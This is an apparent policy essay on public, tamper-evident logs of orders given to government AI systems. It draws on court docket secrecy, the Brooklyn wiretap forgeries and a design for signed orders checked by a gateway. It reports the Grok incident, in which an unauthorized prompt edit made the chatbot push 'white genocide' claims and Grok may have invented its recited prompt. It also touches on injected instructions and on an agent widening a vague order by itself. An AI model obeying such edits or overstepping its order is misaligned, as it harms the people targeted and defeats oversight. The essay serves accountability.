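Smith's main practical remedy is a one-page cover sheet, based on a form that federal courts have used for civil lawsuits since the 1970s. A prosecutor would fill it in when applying for an order, and the public could read it in almost all cases, even if the order was sealed. It has eight items, which the ministry might complete as follows:

| Item on the cover sheet | Possible entry for the ministry's order |
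|---|---|
| Agency making the request | Interior ministry |
| Law it relies on | Communications records act |
| Kind of search or data | Phone records |
| Suspected crime, if specified | Leaking official secrets |
| Company receiving the order, if specified | A national phone company |
| Seal requested, and for how long | Yes, 180 days |
| Delay in telling the target, and for how long | Yes, 180 days |
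| First request, or numbers of related cases | First request |

The entry for the length of the seal may be the most useful, because it gives outsiders a date on which to ask for the order itself. Smith began sealing his own surveillance orders for 180 days, with extensions if the government could justify them. When the blog Grits for Breakfast (2013) asked him how often seals on orders to locate phones were extended, he said that very few, if any, of those orders needed secrecy beyond a year. This is one judge's recollection, but it suggests that an expiry date does little to hinder investigators. An expiry date also means that an order becomes public unless someone acts to keep it secret.

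Surprisingly, the form has no field for the number of people or accounts an order covers. The Washington list usually gives this number, and in the ministry's case it would be the most suspicious detail. The form also depends on the prosecutor's honesty. A prosecutor hunting for a minister's critics can enter "fraud" as the suspected crime, and readers could not discover the lie until they saw the order, and perhaps not even then.

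The journalists also would not learn from a cover sheet without names that the ministry had searched their records. Smith therefore wants the law to require the government to notify targets, after a delay if necessary, and to give them a real chance to challenge the order. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) develops his idea into a cryptographic system that lets the public verify a hidden order once a court reveals it.

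### Dockets that were themselves hidden

The public can learn of a secret order from a docket only if the docket itself is public. Connecticut state courts kept some cases off the public record entirely. Under "level 1" sealing, staff could not disclose even a case's number or title, or list the case on a court calendar. Under "level 2", they could disclose only the number and title. Newspapers learned in 2002 and 2003 that the courts had handled thousands of sealed cases over 38 years. The Hartford Courant reported that judges had selectively sealed divorce and paternity cases involving other judges, celebrities and wealthy executives.

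The newspapers sued for access to the dockets. In *Hartford Courant Company v. Pellegrino* (Katzmann, 2004), a federal appeals court held that the public and press have a qualified First Amendment right to inspect docket sheets. The right is qualified because a court can still close a docket if secrecy is essential to protect a more important interest and the closure goes no further than it must. The appeals court reasoned in part that without an open docket, a higher court cannot tell whether a sealing order exists.

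Once Connecticut's courts came under scrutiny, they moved 103 of their 104 level 1 cases to level 2. Administrators should not have been able to relax the secrecy so easily if judges had ordered it. Katzmann could not tell from the record whether any judge had ordered total secrecy, and sent the case back for the lower court to find out. The parties later agreed to have a state judge review 40 cases that the courts had sealed at level 1 and decide whether to open them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a legal aid group for journalists.

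Connecticut had already changed its rules by the time of the ruling. From July 2003, its courts had to give the public notice of a proposed seal, and judges had to explain why the seal was necessary. The new rules did not apply to older cases.

In 1993, another federal appeals court held that a Florida court had violated the First Amendment by keeping a secret docket alongside its public one, because people cannot ask to see a hearing or transcript they have never heard of. This was close to a paper version of a split view, since the public saw a plausible list of events with some missing.

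The Leopold case extended access to surveillance orders, though on narrower grounds. In 2013 the journalist Jason Leopold asked the federal court in Washington, D.C. to unseal surveillance records. The trial court agreed that most of the relevant considerations favoured disclosure, but refused most of the request because of the work involved. Garland reversed that decision in 2020. He held that applications, orders and dockets are all judicial records, and that the burden of producing them can affect how and when a court releases them but cannot justify keeping them secret forever. He noted that one part of the work, which would have taken one employee nearly twenty weeks, would take five people four weeks.

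The ruling covered only closed investigations, because Leopold's side had lost the chance to argue for immediate access to docket information. It also rested on the common law, which Congress can override, and left the constitutional question open. Congress has told judges to seal wiretap orders and to unseal them only for good cause. The judicial rules on grand juries, which investigate possible crimes, also make secrecy the default.

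By then the D.C. court was already publishing lists of some sealed surveillance applications twice a year, after a six-month delay. But as Garland noted, the lists did not show whether a judge had granted each application. A log of authorizations would need to record whether each request was granted.

In 2022 the same court adopted a standing procedure for unsealing the records themselves, with personal details removed, according to *Federal court issues win for public access* from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. The Washington state court had separately agreed to track certain surveillance requests that don't require a warrant. Individual courts made these changes, while the *Government Surveillance Transparency Act of 2022*, a bill in the US House of Representatives, proposed a nationwide process for asking courts to unseal criminal surveillance orders.

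### The Brooklyn forgeries

Tara Lenich, a supervising prosecutor in Brooklyn, forged wiretap orders without applying to any judge. She wanted to listen to the phone calls of a police detective she had dated and a colleague he was seeing. She cut judges' signatures out of genuine documents, taped them to the false orders and had the orders sent to the phone companies. The Justice Department's indictment, *United States of America against Tara Lenich*, lists seven false 30-day orders for one phone and seventeen for the other between June 2015 and November 2016.

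Lenich used her office's wiretapping equipment. She told colleagues that she was running a confidential investigation and that they should not listen to the recordings. The scheme ended when an investigator noticed that a wiretap had been running for more than a year, which was unusual for the unit, according to a law enforcement source cited in *Assistant District Attorney Pleads Guilty to Wiretapping NYPD Love Interest* (Fisher, 2017). Lenich pleaded guilty and was sentenced to a year and a day, the Associated Press (2018) reported. New York City later agreed to pay up to $3.2 million to people whose conversations she had intercepted, without admitting wrongdoing (*Class Action Looks to Represent Hundreds*).

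Digital signatures would have prevented Lenich from forging orders with scissors and tape, because a digital signature copied from one document does not verify on another. They would not have helped if she had obtained a judge's signing key. Checking a docket could have caught the false orders even then, as long as only the court clerk could add entries. When the first false order arrived in June 2015, the phone company could have looked up its case number, found nothing and called the court. If each entry also included a hash of the order, the company could have detected a false order that reused the case number of a genuine wiretap, because the hashes would not have matched.

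Discovering the false orders required comparing the docket with the orders that the phone companies received. Publishing the docket alone would not have exposed them, because they were not on it. The court could have made the comparison without publishing the docket, by collecting a list of orders from the companies every month, which would have exposed the scheme in weeks instead of 17 months. Frankle and colleagues, who mention the Brooklyn case as a threat their system should address, acknowledge that technology alone cannot make a log match what happens in the world.

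Lenich also sent the phone companies grand jury subpoenas to identify people who had called or texted the two phones. This was much closer to valid-key misuse, because prosecutors in her office could issue these subpoenas without asking a judge if they believed in good faith that the information was relevant to an investigation. Lenich had the authority but no such investigation. A docket of judges' orders would not have included the subpoenas. In a broader log, they would have looked like ordinary requests from a prosecutor entitled to make them, and someone would still have had to ask which case they were for.

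### Rules that nobody published

The phone companies had no reason to check a docket, because a wiretap order took effect without being listed on one. Since the 1930s, however, the US government has required general rules that bind the public to be published before they have legal force. It introduced this requirement after an embarrassing mistake over "hot oil", oil that companies produced or shipped in breach of official limits.

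In August 1933, President Franklin Roosevelt approved a code for the oil industry. One paragraph banned producing more than an assigned quota. The following month, an executive order amending the code accidentally removed that paragraph. The government had no official gazette where people could look up such changes, and almost nobody noticed for about a year. Prosecutors brought cases under the missing paragraph, and defendants and judges assumed it was still there.

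Government lawyers discovered the mistake in 1934, when hot oil cases were already on their way to the Supreme Court. They abandoned one appeal, and Roosevelt restored the paragraph that September. In *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan*, decided in January 1935, the Court noted that the people affected, the prosecutors and the courts had all been unaware of the change. It struck down a separate part of the oil controls because Congress had given the president too much discretion.

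Congress passed the Federal Register Act that July, and the first issue of the new gazette, the Federal Register, appeared in March 1936. Officials must file the documents the Act covers at a central office, which records the day and hour of filing and lets the public inspect a copy. Until a document is filed and open to inspection, it generally has no force against anyone who does not already know about it. Because an unpublished rule may not work, officials have much the same reason to publish that browsers give certificate authorities.

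But Congress made an exception for presidential orders that apply only to federal agencies, or to federal employees in their official roles. Under a similar exception, a ministry could instruct its own AI system to search the journalists' phone records without publishing anything.

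## Which instructions to AI are already recorded or published?

Outsiders can already read some of the instructions that people give AI systems. Some companies publish their chatbots' general rules, and officials' chat histories occasionally come out through information requests. But nobody set up these records to catch improper orders, and most official records of AI use contain no individual orders. Germany plans a system for software permissions that would come closer to an authorization log, but has not built it yet.

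| Record | What it contains | Who can read it | Would tampering show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok's published prompt | Standing instructions to a chatbot | Anyone | Only to someone with an older copy |
| Officials' chat histories | Individual questions and instructions | People who request them, subject to exemptions | Usually not |
| EU logs for high-risk AI (from December 2027) | Events while a system runs | The companies and agencies involved, and regulators on request | The law does not require it |
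| US inventories of AI uses | Systems and their purposes | Anyone, except for withheld entries | Only to someone with an older copy |
| German permission log (planned) | Changes to what government software may access | External auditors | Yes |

### Grok's published prompt

A system prompt is text that a company places before every conversation with its chatbot to set the chatbot's role and rules. Users usually can't see it. Editing the system prompt is the quickest way to change how a chatbot behaves, because it requires no retraining.

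In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions with rants about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized change made to the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI admitted that someone had got around its review process. According to The Decoder, xAI had given a similar explanation in February, when it blamed a former OpenAI employee for an earlier change.

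This was close to valid-key misuse, because whoever edited the prompt evidently had working access to it and Grok followed the new text as it would any other. xAI restored the old prompt and promised stricter reviews and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change.

GitHub gives xAI's record of its prompts some protection against tampering. Each saved version has a hash that depends on the version before it, so altering an old prompt changes every later hash. But no independent witness countersigns the versions, so xAI could still replace the entire history, and only people who had kept a copy would notice.

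A bigger weakness is that the published prompt may not be the one in use. If an employee edits Grok's live prompt but not the copy on GitHub, the public copy won't show the change. xAI could make its servers load the prompt only from the public copy, but outsiders would have to trust the company about that too. The published text is also a template, with passages that apply only under certain settings, so the instructions can vary between conversations.

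Users can ask Grok to recite its prompt, but the answer is poor evidence of what the prompt contains. Grok produced a passage telling it to treat "white genocide" as real and to bring this up even in unrelated conversations. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, quotes the passage but warns that Grok may have made it up. The essay also mentions a theory that the instruction came through a separate tool connected to Grok, in which case even an accurate copy of the prompt would not have contained it.

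### The case for publishing prompts

AI Futures Project still wants every AI company to publish its prompts and governments to consider requiring this. A country without leading AI companies could help, because a rule in one large market would probably lead companies to publish everywhere. The group worries most about manipulation subtler than in the Grok case, such as a chatbot that gradually steers its users towards the owner's opinions. People noticed the problem with Grok within hours because its answers were absurd, but a well-written biased instruction might go unnoticed for months unless people could read it.

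A company could also train a bias into the model without putting any sign of it in the prompt. AI Futures Project therefore also asks companies to publish their model specs, the documents that set out the values they train a model to have. OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less done so by the time of the essay.

A spec can determine whom an AI system obeys. One company's spec might require its AI to obey the chief executive even when that breaks the AI's usual ethical rules. Another's might require the AI to accept only lawful orders that come through normal company procedures. If the first spec were public, people could object before the executive used that power. But a spec grants standing authority, and it would not list the orders the executive later gave under it. Similarly, the published prompt for the ministry's AI system might include the harmless-sounding instruction "help authorized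 staff search phone records" without revealing anything about the 40 journalists.

AI Futures Project expects ordinary law to deter companies from publishing a false prompt or spec. Most food companies don't lie about calories, for example, because regulators, investors and customers punish a lie more harshly than silence. The group also proposes legal protection and rewards for whistleblowers, so that an employee told to train an AI system on a secret spec could safely report it.

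This answer is reasonable for companies, but a ministry has no investors or customers to lose, and it may be able to classify its prompt, so that an employee who revealed it could be prosecuted. Fear of being caught lying works best as a check on published prompts when someone outside the organisation can impose a penalty.

The essay allows some secrecy. A spec might list bomb-making methods that the AI must never mention, and publishing the list would defeat its purpose. The company could black out that passage, explain why, and have outside experts confirm that it contains nothing else. Readers would then have to rely on the experts for what the passage contains.

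### Officials' chat histories

Chat histories, unlike prompts and specs, contain individual instructions. In March 2025 New Scientist used the UK's freedom-of-information law to obtain the ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. Kyle had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts to appear on. The department at first refused because the records mixed official and personal use, but agreed once the magazine asked only for the official part.

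Kyle asked for information and advice, which did not give an AI system permission to act. But officials now also use AI agents, which carry out tasks, and someone could request an agent's instructions in the same way. Such requests would have limits. The magazine knew to ask because Kyle had spoken publicly about using ChatGPT, whereas the journalists in the ministry example don't know that anyone searched their records. The department also decided which conversations were official, and an outsider could not tell whether somebody had deleted one first.

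In the United States, an official's prompt can be a federal record. The Federal Records Act covers recorded information in any format if an agency makes or receives it in the course of public business and it is worth preserving. There is a strong case for preserving an instruction to an agent that leads to a decision about someone's benefits. Agencies may generally destroy short-lived working material, such as a request to shorten an email, once they no longer need it.

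The official who wrote the prompt is often the person best placed to draw that line. Forethought's proposal to designate all logs of government AI use as federal records would remove this discretion. Even then, the public would have to request the logs, and the agency could withhold material about a continuing investigation, which is presumably how the ministry would describe its search of the journalists' records.

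### Automatic logs under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow "the automatic recording of events (logs) over the lifetime of the system". According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), this requirement applies from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and some police work, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027.

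The logs are mainly meant to reveal malfunctions and other risks. The companies that supply high-risk systems and the organisations that use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and regulators can ask to see them. The Act gives the public no right to read the logs, and Article 12 does not require them to be tamper-evident. The Act also exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, so a ministry that could classify its search as national security would not have to keep logs under the Act.

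Article 12 of the EU AI Act sets its most specific logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. The logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Article 12 does not require them to include the person who ordered the search.

An event log can record an action accurately without showing whether anyone authorized it. In Zhao's hypothetical example, a firm promises that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the firm. The agent emails a document to a press address after somebody clicks "confirm" in the chat window. The agent's log shows the click, and the mail server's log shows the delivery, but the server that issues formal permissions has none on file for this email. If the firm's policy requires a formal permission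 and that server's records are complete, the promise was false.

An auditor can reach this verdict only because a different system wrote each of the three logs and the firm's policy defines what counts as approval. Zhao points out that Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a claim like the firm's. A company could meet the duty to log events and still be unable to prove that a person had approved them.

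Unlike Article 12, a draft internet standard for AI agents would require audit records that reveal tampering. However, Zhao notes that these records would have to include the action an agent requested but could omit details such as the recipient of an email. If the ministry recorded only the required minimum, its log might show a search of phone records but not the 40 numbers, which are the only suspicious part.

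### US inventories of AI uses

US federal agencies must list their uses of AI every year. The requirement began with an executive order in President Trump's first term, and Congress later wrote it into law (Langevin, 2025, *AI Accountability Starts with Government Transparency*). Each entry gives the agency, the system's purpose and outputs, and whether the agency bought the system commercially. Under the rules Langevin describes, agencies also had to report more about systems that could affect people's rights or safety, including whether people could contest a decision. Agencies can withhold some uses from the public list.

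The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found the early lists unreliable. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined 23 civilian agencies, of which 20 reported about 1,200 current and planned uses. Only five of the 20 gave complete information on every use. The other 15 had gaps or errors, such as not stating whether a system was already running, and two had listed things they later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 to correct their inventories. It found that gaps remained in the next inventory the Department of Homeland Security submitted.

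The lists have since grown faster than they have improved. On 14 April 2026 the government disclosed 3,611 active or planned uses, 70% more than in the last list from the Biden administration. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*, an essay rather than an audit, reports that most descriptions are a single sentence. Agencies also apply the label "high impact" inconsistently, and current policy requires them to involve the public only for uses with that label.

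Even a perfect inventory would list AI systems but not the orders given to use them. One entry in the 2026 list covers software from the company Palantir that scans grant applications to the Department of Health and Human Services for conflicts with the administration's policies. Because of that entry, critics can argue over whether the government should use the software, but they cannot see whether an official told staff to run it again on one charity's application or to leave out a political ally's. In the ministry example, the inventory might truthfully list an "AI tool for searching communications data", and the entry would be the same before and after the search.

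The EU is planning a similar register for high-risk systems, with a non-public section for police and border agencies. A 2016 French law, praised by Schneier on Security, comes somewhat closer to covering individual cases. It requires the government to tell people when it has used an algorithm to make an administrative decision about them. They can then ask for the algorithm's rules and appeal to a human. This notice reaches the person most likely to object, but only after a formal decision, and a secret search may never lead to one.

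### Germany's planned permission log

Germany's planned restricted log, described earlier, would record changes to permissions. It is part of a blueprint for how government programs may use one another's services, such as citizens' mailboxes and payment systems. The state of Saxony-Anhalt developed the blueprint with FITKO, the office that coordinates IT between the federal and state governments.

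The blueprint distinguishes coarse permissions, which determine whether a program may use a service at all, from fine permissions, which determine what it may do there, down to individual data fields. According to IT-Planungsrat, the central system would manage the coarse permissions, and each service would manage its own fine ones because only its operators understand the data well enough.

The log would record only central events, such as changing the access rules, granting credentials to a program, blocking a program or an organisation, and withdrawing or restoring access. It would also record which version of the rules each service had received, so an auditor could tell whether a service was using outdated rules. It would not record what a program did with its access.

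Suppose the ministry's AI system needed new permission to use the phone-records service. An administrator who granted it on Monday and removed it on Tuesday would leave two permanent entries in the central log, and an auditor could ask what had happened in between. But if the AI system already had access, Monday's order to look up 40 journalists would not change any coarse permission, so the central log would not record it. The phone-records service might have a local record, but each service decides how to keep one.

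### Personal data and the German log

The designers chose to leave data identifying people or organisations out of the central log. This makes it much easier to let auditors read everything. It also avoids a conflict with the EU's data protection law, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Erasure requests are hard to fulfil when nobody can delete anything from the log.

The decision is hard to carry out because some entries record the blocking of an organisation or changes to its attributes, and it is not obvious how these could be useful without indicating which organisation they concern. The blueprint's list of open questions still includes which fields might contain personal data and how to reconcile erasure with an append-only log. The long version from IT-Planungsrat suggests pseudonyms or hashes as possible answers. With either, an auditor who found a suspicious entry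 would need a local log to learn whose it was, and the central log's protection against tampering does not extend to local logs.

The log would run in the same operating environment as the security monitoring system, separate from the three environments that handle registration, identities and access rules. All three would report to the log, so an administrator who changed a rule should not also be able to suppress the record of that change. The designers have not decided whether to use independent witnesses, so the log could still show different versions to different readers (a split view).

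### Has Germany built it?

Germany's log of API authorizations is not yet running. The IT Planning Council approved the pilot on 17 June 2026 (Lane, 2026, *Germany Built the API Authorization Blueprint the Rest of Government Needs*). The plan in *Föderale API-Autorisierungsinfrastruktur* (Hoose and Altmann, 2026) starts with a demonstration that uses mock components, followed by a trial of the permission system with a real government service, and then a basic version of the log. The budget is €500,000 for about nine months, which would take the pilot to roughly the council's March 2027 meeting. Buying software, building the full system and moving services onto it would come later.

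The trial seems to be under way. Baum (2026) promised early results from it in *Register Once, Integrate Everywhere*, the announcement of an October conference talk. The announcement covers security standards and program registration but does not mention the log.

The planners have provisionally chosen Tessera, an open-source program for building such logs, but they want a dedicated trial before relying on it. Most experience with Tessera comes from public logs that receive huge numbers of entries. The German log would receive far fewer and would limit who can read them. The planners also haven't decided on the format of the entries or how long to keep them.

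The blueprint leaves AI agents for a separate, later design because the relevant standards are still changing. IT-Planungsrat considers the existing credentials and rules a suitable foundation for that design. It says standards groups are working on problems such as how to show whom an agent is acting for and how to trace authority when one agent passes a task to another.

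## How would a public log of AI authorizations work?

Nobody appears to have published a complete design for a public authorization log. The design below combines parts that engineers have published separately, and nobody has tested the combination. Some parts, such as certificate logs, already work on a large scale, while others are prototypes or exist only on paper.

It has five steps:

1. An official writes an order in a fixed format and signs it.
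2. At least two independent logs add the order and return proof that they have done so.
3. A checking gateway, which is a program between the AI system and its tools, verifies the order and the proof.
4. The AI system acts, and the record of each action cites the order.
5. Any change or cancellation goes into the logs as a new entry.

Officials would log their orders because unlogged orders would not work, which is also why certificate authorities log certificates. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a similar sequence for people who use AI agents. The user signs a permission with a scope and a time window, and an append-only log publishes it before the agent starts. The protocol is one person's draft and has not been adopted as a standard.

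### Writing the order

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes the closest published model for the order itself, a signed permission called a mandate, after the civil-law contract under which one person acts for another. A mandate specifies who is giving the permission, which AI agent may use it, which tools the agent may use and for how long. For each tool, the issuer chooses whether the agent may act immediately or must wait for a person to confirm.

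The limits in a mandate have to be simple tests, such as a number range or a list of allowed values, so that the software can output a one-line explanation of each decision. For example, a mandate could include the limit "no more than 40 phone numbers" but not "only numbers relevant to the inquiry", because the software would have to judge what is relevant.

A mandate has a field for its purpose but none for its legal basis, which an official's order needs. Smith's cover sheet for sealed surveillance orders, described earlier, is a good model for that part. Suppose the law lets the interior ministry start an urgent search of phone records, as long as a judge approves it within 48 hours. The ministry's order for the journalists' records might then look like this:

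| Field | The ministry's order | Public? |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer's role | Deputy head, leak inquiries | Yes, without the name |
| Legal basis | Communications records act, urgent cases | Yes |
| Purpose | Suspected leak of official secrets | Yes |
| AI system | Records search agent, version 4 | Yes |
| Permitted action | Search call records, but not message contents | Yes |
| Scope | 40 listed phone numbers, calls since 1 January | Only the count and the dates |
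| Start and end | 1 March to 7 March | Yes |
| Approvers | None yet; judge's approval due by 3 March | Yes, by role |
| Earlier order | None | Yes |

The public entry would contain a commitment in place of the 40 numbers. A commitment is a value that fixes the list without revealing it. If the ministry later reveals the list, anyone can use the commitment to check that it hasn't changed. The gateway would receive the list itself and check it against the commitment.

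Fixed fields also make a log much easier to search. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) planted a simulated failure in an AI agent's records and then searched for the safety check that had assessed it. A text search of ordinary logs returned 79 matches, only one of them correct, while a search by field returned only the correct one. The researchers wrote both the failure and the queries themselves, so the results of a real investigation would probably be less clear-cut.

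### Entering the order in the logs

The official's software sends the order to the logs. Organisations outside the ministry should run these, perhaps the court service, the national audit office and a university. Each log checks that the order has the right format and a known official's signature, but not whether the order is proper. It then adds the order, publishes a new checkpoint for witnesses to countersign, and returns a receipt with an inclusion proof.

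*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) is now an internet standard for services like this. A company signs a statement about a product, and the service checks that the statement meets the service's own policy, records it and returns a receipt. *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026) and *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) are drafts that adapt the standard to AI agents. Both cover records of what an agent did, so someone would still have to write the equivalent for orders given to an agent.

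If there were three logs and the gateway required proof from any two, one log could fail without stopping the government's work, and no single operator could block an order it disliked.

The gateway can be stricter than a browser, which relies on receipts to avoid slowing connections. A ministry gives relatively few orders, and a records search can usually wait for the log to add the entry and for witnesses to countersign the checkpoint.

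### The gateway's checks

Before letting the AI system use the phone-records tool, the gateway checks that:

- the signature belongs to an official whose role allows this kind of order
- the order names this AI system and is still in force
- the requested search is within the order's scope
- two inclusion proofs lead to checkpoints that enough witnesses have countersigned
- nobody has already used up the order

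*Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) lists similar properties, including replay resistance, which stops people from reusing an old permission, and request binding, which ties a permission to a particular request.

The gateway should be ordinary software, with no AI model taking part in the decision. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) requires the gateway to always give the same decision for the same inputs, and to refuse if a permission is invalid or the rules are unavailable. Racioppi makes the same choice. Neither an AI system nor someone who hides instructions in a document it reads can then persuade the gateway to allow an action.

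The checks would be fast. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measured about 4 microseconds to verify an inclusion proof and 26 to verify a signature on an Apple M4 Pro chip. An order with one issuer, two logs and three witnesses per log has nine signatures and two proofs. At those speeds, the gateway could verify all of them in about a quarter of a millisecond.

Apple already uses a similar check for software rather than orders. Before an Apple device sends an AI request to the company's Private Cloud Compute servers, the device consults a public log to verify the software those servers are running. If the log is inconsistent, the device withholds the request and alerts the user.

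The ministry's order passes every check because the official's role allows urgent searches and the judge's deadline is two days away. The search goes ahead on Monday morning. If the law had required a judge's approval first, the gateway could have blocked the order until the judge had also signed it.

### Acting under the order

The AI system searches the 40 numbers, and the internal record of each search cites the public order. An inspector with access to those records can find every search made under the order, or find out who ordered a particular search. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person in all their computer systems. Showing that no search took place without an order is harder because, as Zhao points out,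 it requires a comparison with a record that the AI system does not write.

An AI system may divide the work among other agents. Under Racioppi's rule, an agent can pass on all or part of its permission but can never add to it. If the records search agent gave ten numbers to each of four helpers, each helper could search only those ten. If a person had to confirm each search, the helpers would have to wait for confirmation too.

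A vague order causes more trouble. Suppose the official had written only "find the source of the leak", and the AI system had decided by itself to search 40 journalists' records. The signature would prove that the official's key had signed the order, but not that the official had intended that search. Surapani and colleagues consider this an open problem that more cryptography cannot solve. They suggest involving a person in consequential actions. The gateway could enforce this by requiring a separate entry for each use of a sensitive tool, however broad the original order. Without that requirement, officials would have a reason to write vague orders.

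### Changing or cancelling an order

On Tuesday the official decides to search 12 more numbers. Nobody can edit the first order because it is already in the logs, so the official signs a second one that links to it. By Wednesday evening no judge has approved either order. A monitor can detect this without knowing anything about the case, because the first entry included a deadline and no approval followed. Detecting missed deadlines like this is probably the most useful thing simple software could do with such a log.

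A ministry lawyer then cancels both orders. The cancellation is another signed entry, and the originals stay in the log. Under Racioppi's rules, a gateway must refuse requests if its list of cancellations is too old, so nobody can keep using a cancelled order by cutting off the gateway's updates. The gateway in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) checks for cancellation at every request, so a cancellation stops an agent at its next action instead of when its credentials expire.

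*Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), another internet draft, treats authorization as a state that changes over time. An auditor who read the ministry's entries this way could work out that the AI system was allowed to search 40 numbers on Monday, 52 by Tuesday night and none after the cancellation.

Racioppi also lets an issuer approve an action after the fact by adding a new record. In a government log, such an approval would be dated after the original order, so everyone could see that it came late.

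### Choosing what to log

The most important design decision is which authorizations go into the log. transparency.dev's *How to design a verifiable system* warns against logging too little to gain any benefit and against logging so much that sensitive information gets out. Here are four options for a ministry with 20,000 staff who use AI. The counts are illustrative.

| What the ministry logs | Entries per day | Privacy | Cost | Readability |
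|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing permissions | 10 | Little personal data | Very low | One person can read them all |
| Changes to system prompts | 5 | Little personal data, but may reveal safeguards | Very low | Short, but readers need some expertise |
| High-consequence orders | 200 | Names and numbers need hiding | Mostly officials' time | A few hours' reading |
| Every prompt | 500,000 | Exposes staff and the public | High, mainly for removing personal details | Only software can read them all |

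The first figure assumes 900 standing permissions that officials renew every 90 days, and the second assumes 50 AI systems whose prompts change every ten days. The figure for high-consequence orders assumes that 400 officials each give one every other day. The last figure is 25 prompts per person per day, but AI agents that prompt one another could multiply it many times.

**Standing permissions** define what a role or an AI system may do until further notice. They are easy to publish, and a new one can be alarming, for example if it lets a passport office search phone records. But, as with Germany's planned permission log, Monday's order would add no entry if the leak inquiries unit already had access.

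**Changes to system prompts** matter because one edit can affect every later conversation. A log of these changes would have recorded the one behind Grok's "white genocide" answers if xAI's servers had rejected unlogged prompts. It would not record the search of the journalists' records, because that search needed no change to the prompt.

**High-consequence orders** can seriously harm somebody, such as an order to search private records or freeze a bank account. Of the three smaller categories, only this one would show the ministry's order. Someone has to decide which orders count, and a ministry would prefer a short list. It would be safer to define the category by the tool the AI system uses than by the official's description of the order. An official can describe a search as routine, but the AI system still has to use the phone-records tool, and the gateway can require a logged order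 for every use of it.

Logging **every prompt** would capture the ministry's order, along with a great deal else. At a minute per entry, one person could read 200 high-consequence orders in a little over three hours, but reading 500,000 prompts would take more than 1,000 people a full eight-hour day. Software could read them instead, and AI models are now good enough to pick out many of the suspicious ones.

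Data volume would not be much of an obstacle either. According to transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, monitors must download and inspect every entry at least once, even if they care about only some of them. If prompts averaged 2,000 characters, each monitor would download only about a gigabyte a day.

Privacy is the much stronger objection. Officials paste letters from the public into AI systems, and those letters include medical details and complaints about neighbours. Surapani and colleagues warn that even a private log of everything an agent does would be a valuable target for attackers. Publishing the log would give them its contents without a break-in, and removing personal details from 500,000 prompts a day would be expensive and unreliable.

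A sensible compromise would be to publish the three smaller categories, about 215 entries a day, and keep prompts in a restricted log. If large orders attract more attention than small ones, the official could avoid that attention by giving 40 orders for one number each instead of one order for 40. Surapani and colleagues found no existing mechanism that limits the total an agent can learn from many separately permitted steps. A monitor could at least add up the orders from each office and would notice 40 in one morning.

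### The AI 2040 plan

A transparency plan from July 2026 goes much further for datacenters used for AI research. The plan is part of AI 2040, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow down and jointly supervise AI development. Under the plan's preferred option, companies would do frontier AI research only in these datacenters, and almost everything in them would be public, including code, prompts and the AI systems' written reasoning.

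Prompts would first go into an internal database rather than being published automatically, and anyone could request material from it. To stop people from smuggling out the models, the plan limits all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. People would bid for a share of that capacity, and a free public database would receive a copy of everything that left. A second public record would cover what researchers did with the computers.

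The plan has large exceptions. Nobody, inside or outside the companies, could directly view the models' weights (the numbers that training produces), their internal activity or some of the training data. Most people's use of AI would also stay private, because it would take place in separate datacenters. These datacenters would have to record high-risk work, such as building robots or research relevant to engineered pandemics, and pass the records to safety researchers. Other uses could go unrecorded if the model was less capable than the most advanced ones.

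The ministry's search would most likely fall under "other uses", because it is not AI research and phone records are not on the plan's list of dangerous fields. The plan could therefore make an AI researcher's prompts public while leaving no trace of the order to search 40 journalists' records. This is a gap only if one expects the plan to replace an authorization log, since its main purpose is to let outsiders scrutinise how companies build AI, including whether they have given a model secret loyalties.

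One of the plan's arguments does apply to a public log of AI authorizations. A rule-breaker can try to outwit a few overworked government auditors, but cannot predict what everyone else will look for in a public record. The plan also concedes that openness could discourage companies from safety research that might embarrass them. A public log could similarly lead officials to avoid orders that are lawful but awkward to explain.

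### What the prototypes have measured

Several researchers built tamper-evident logs for AI agents in 2026, including Beshane, Zhang (PunkGo), Seyedkazemi Ardebili (*NovaFabric*, 2026), and Bindschaedler and colleagues.

| Prototype | What it records | Typical time per record | Top speed measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Agents' actions on a person's own computer | Up to 1.3 milliseconds | About 400 per second |
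| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Each action, from proposal to result | 0.05 milliseconds | Not reported |
| Beshane, without waiting for the disk | Decisions to allow or block a request | 0.14 milliseconds | About 27,000 per second |
| Beshane, waiting for the disk | The same | 16 milliseconds | About 242 per second |
| Seyedkazemi Ardebili | Whole agent sessions | Over 26 seconds for the slowest 1% | About 62 per second |

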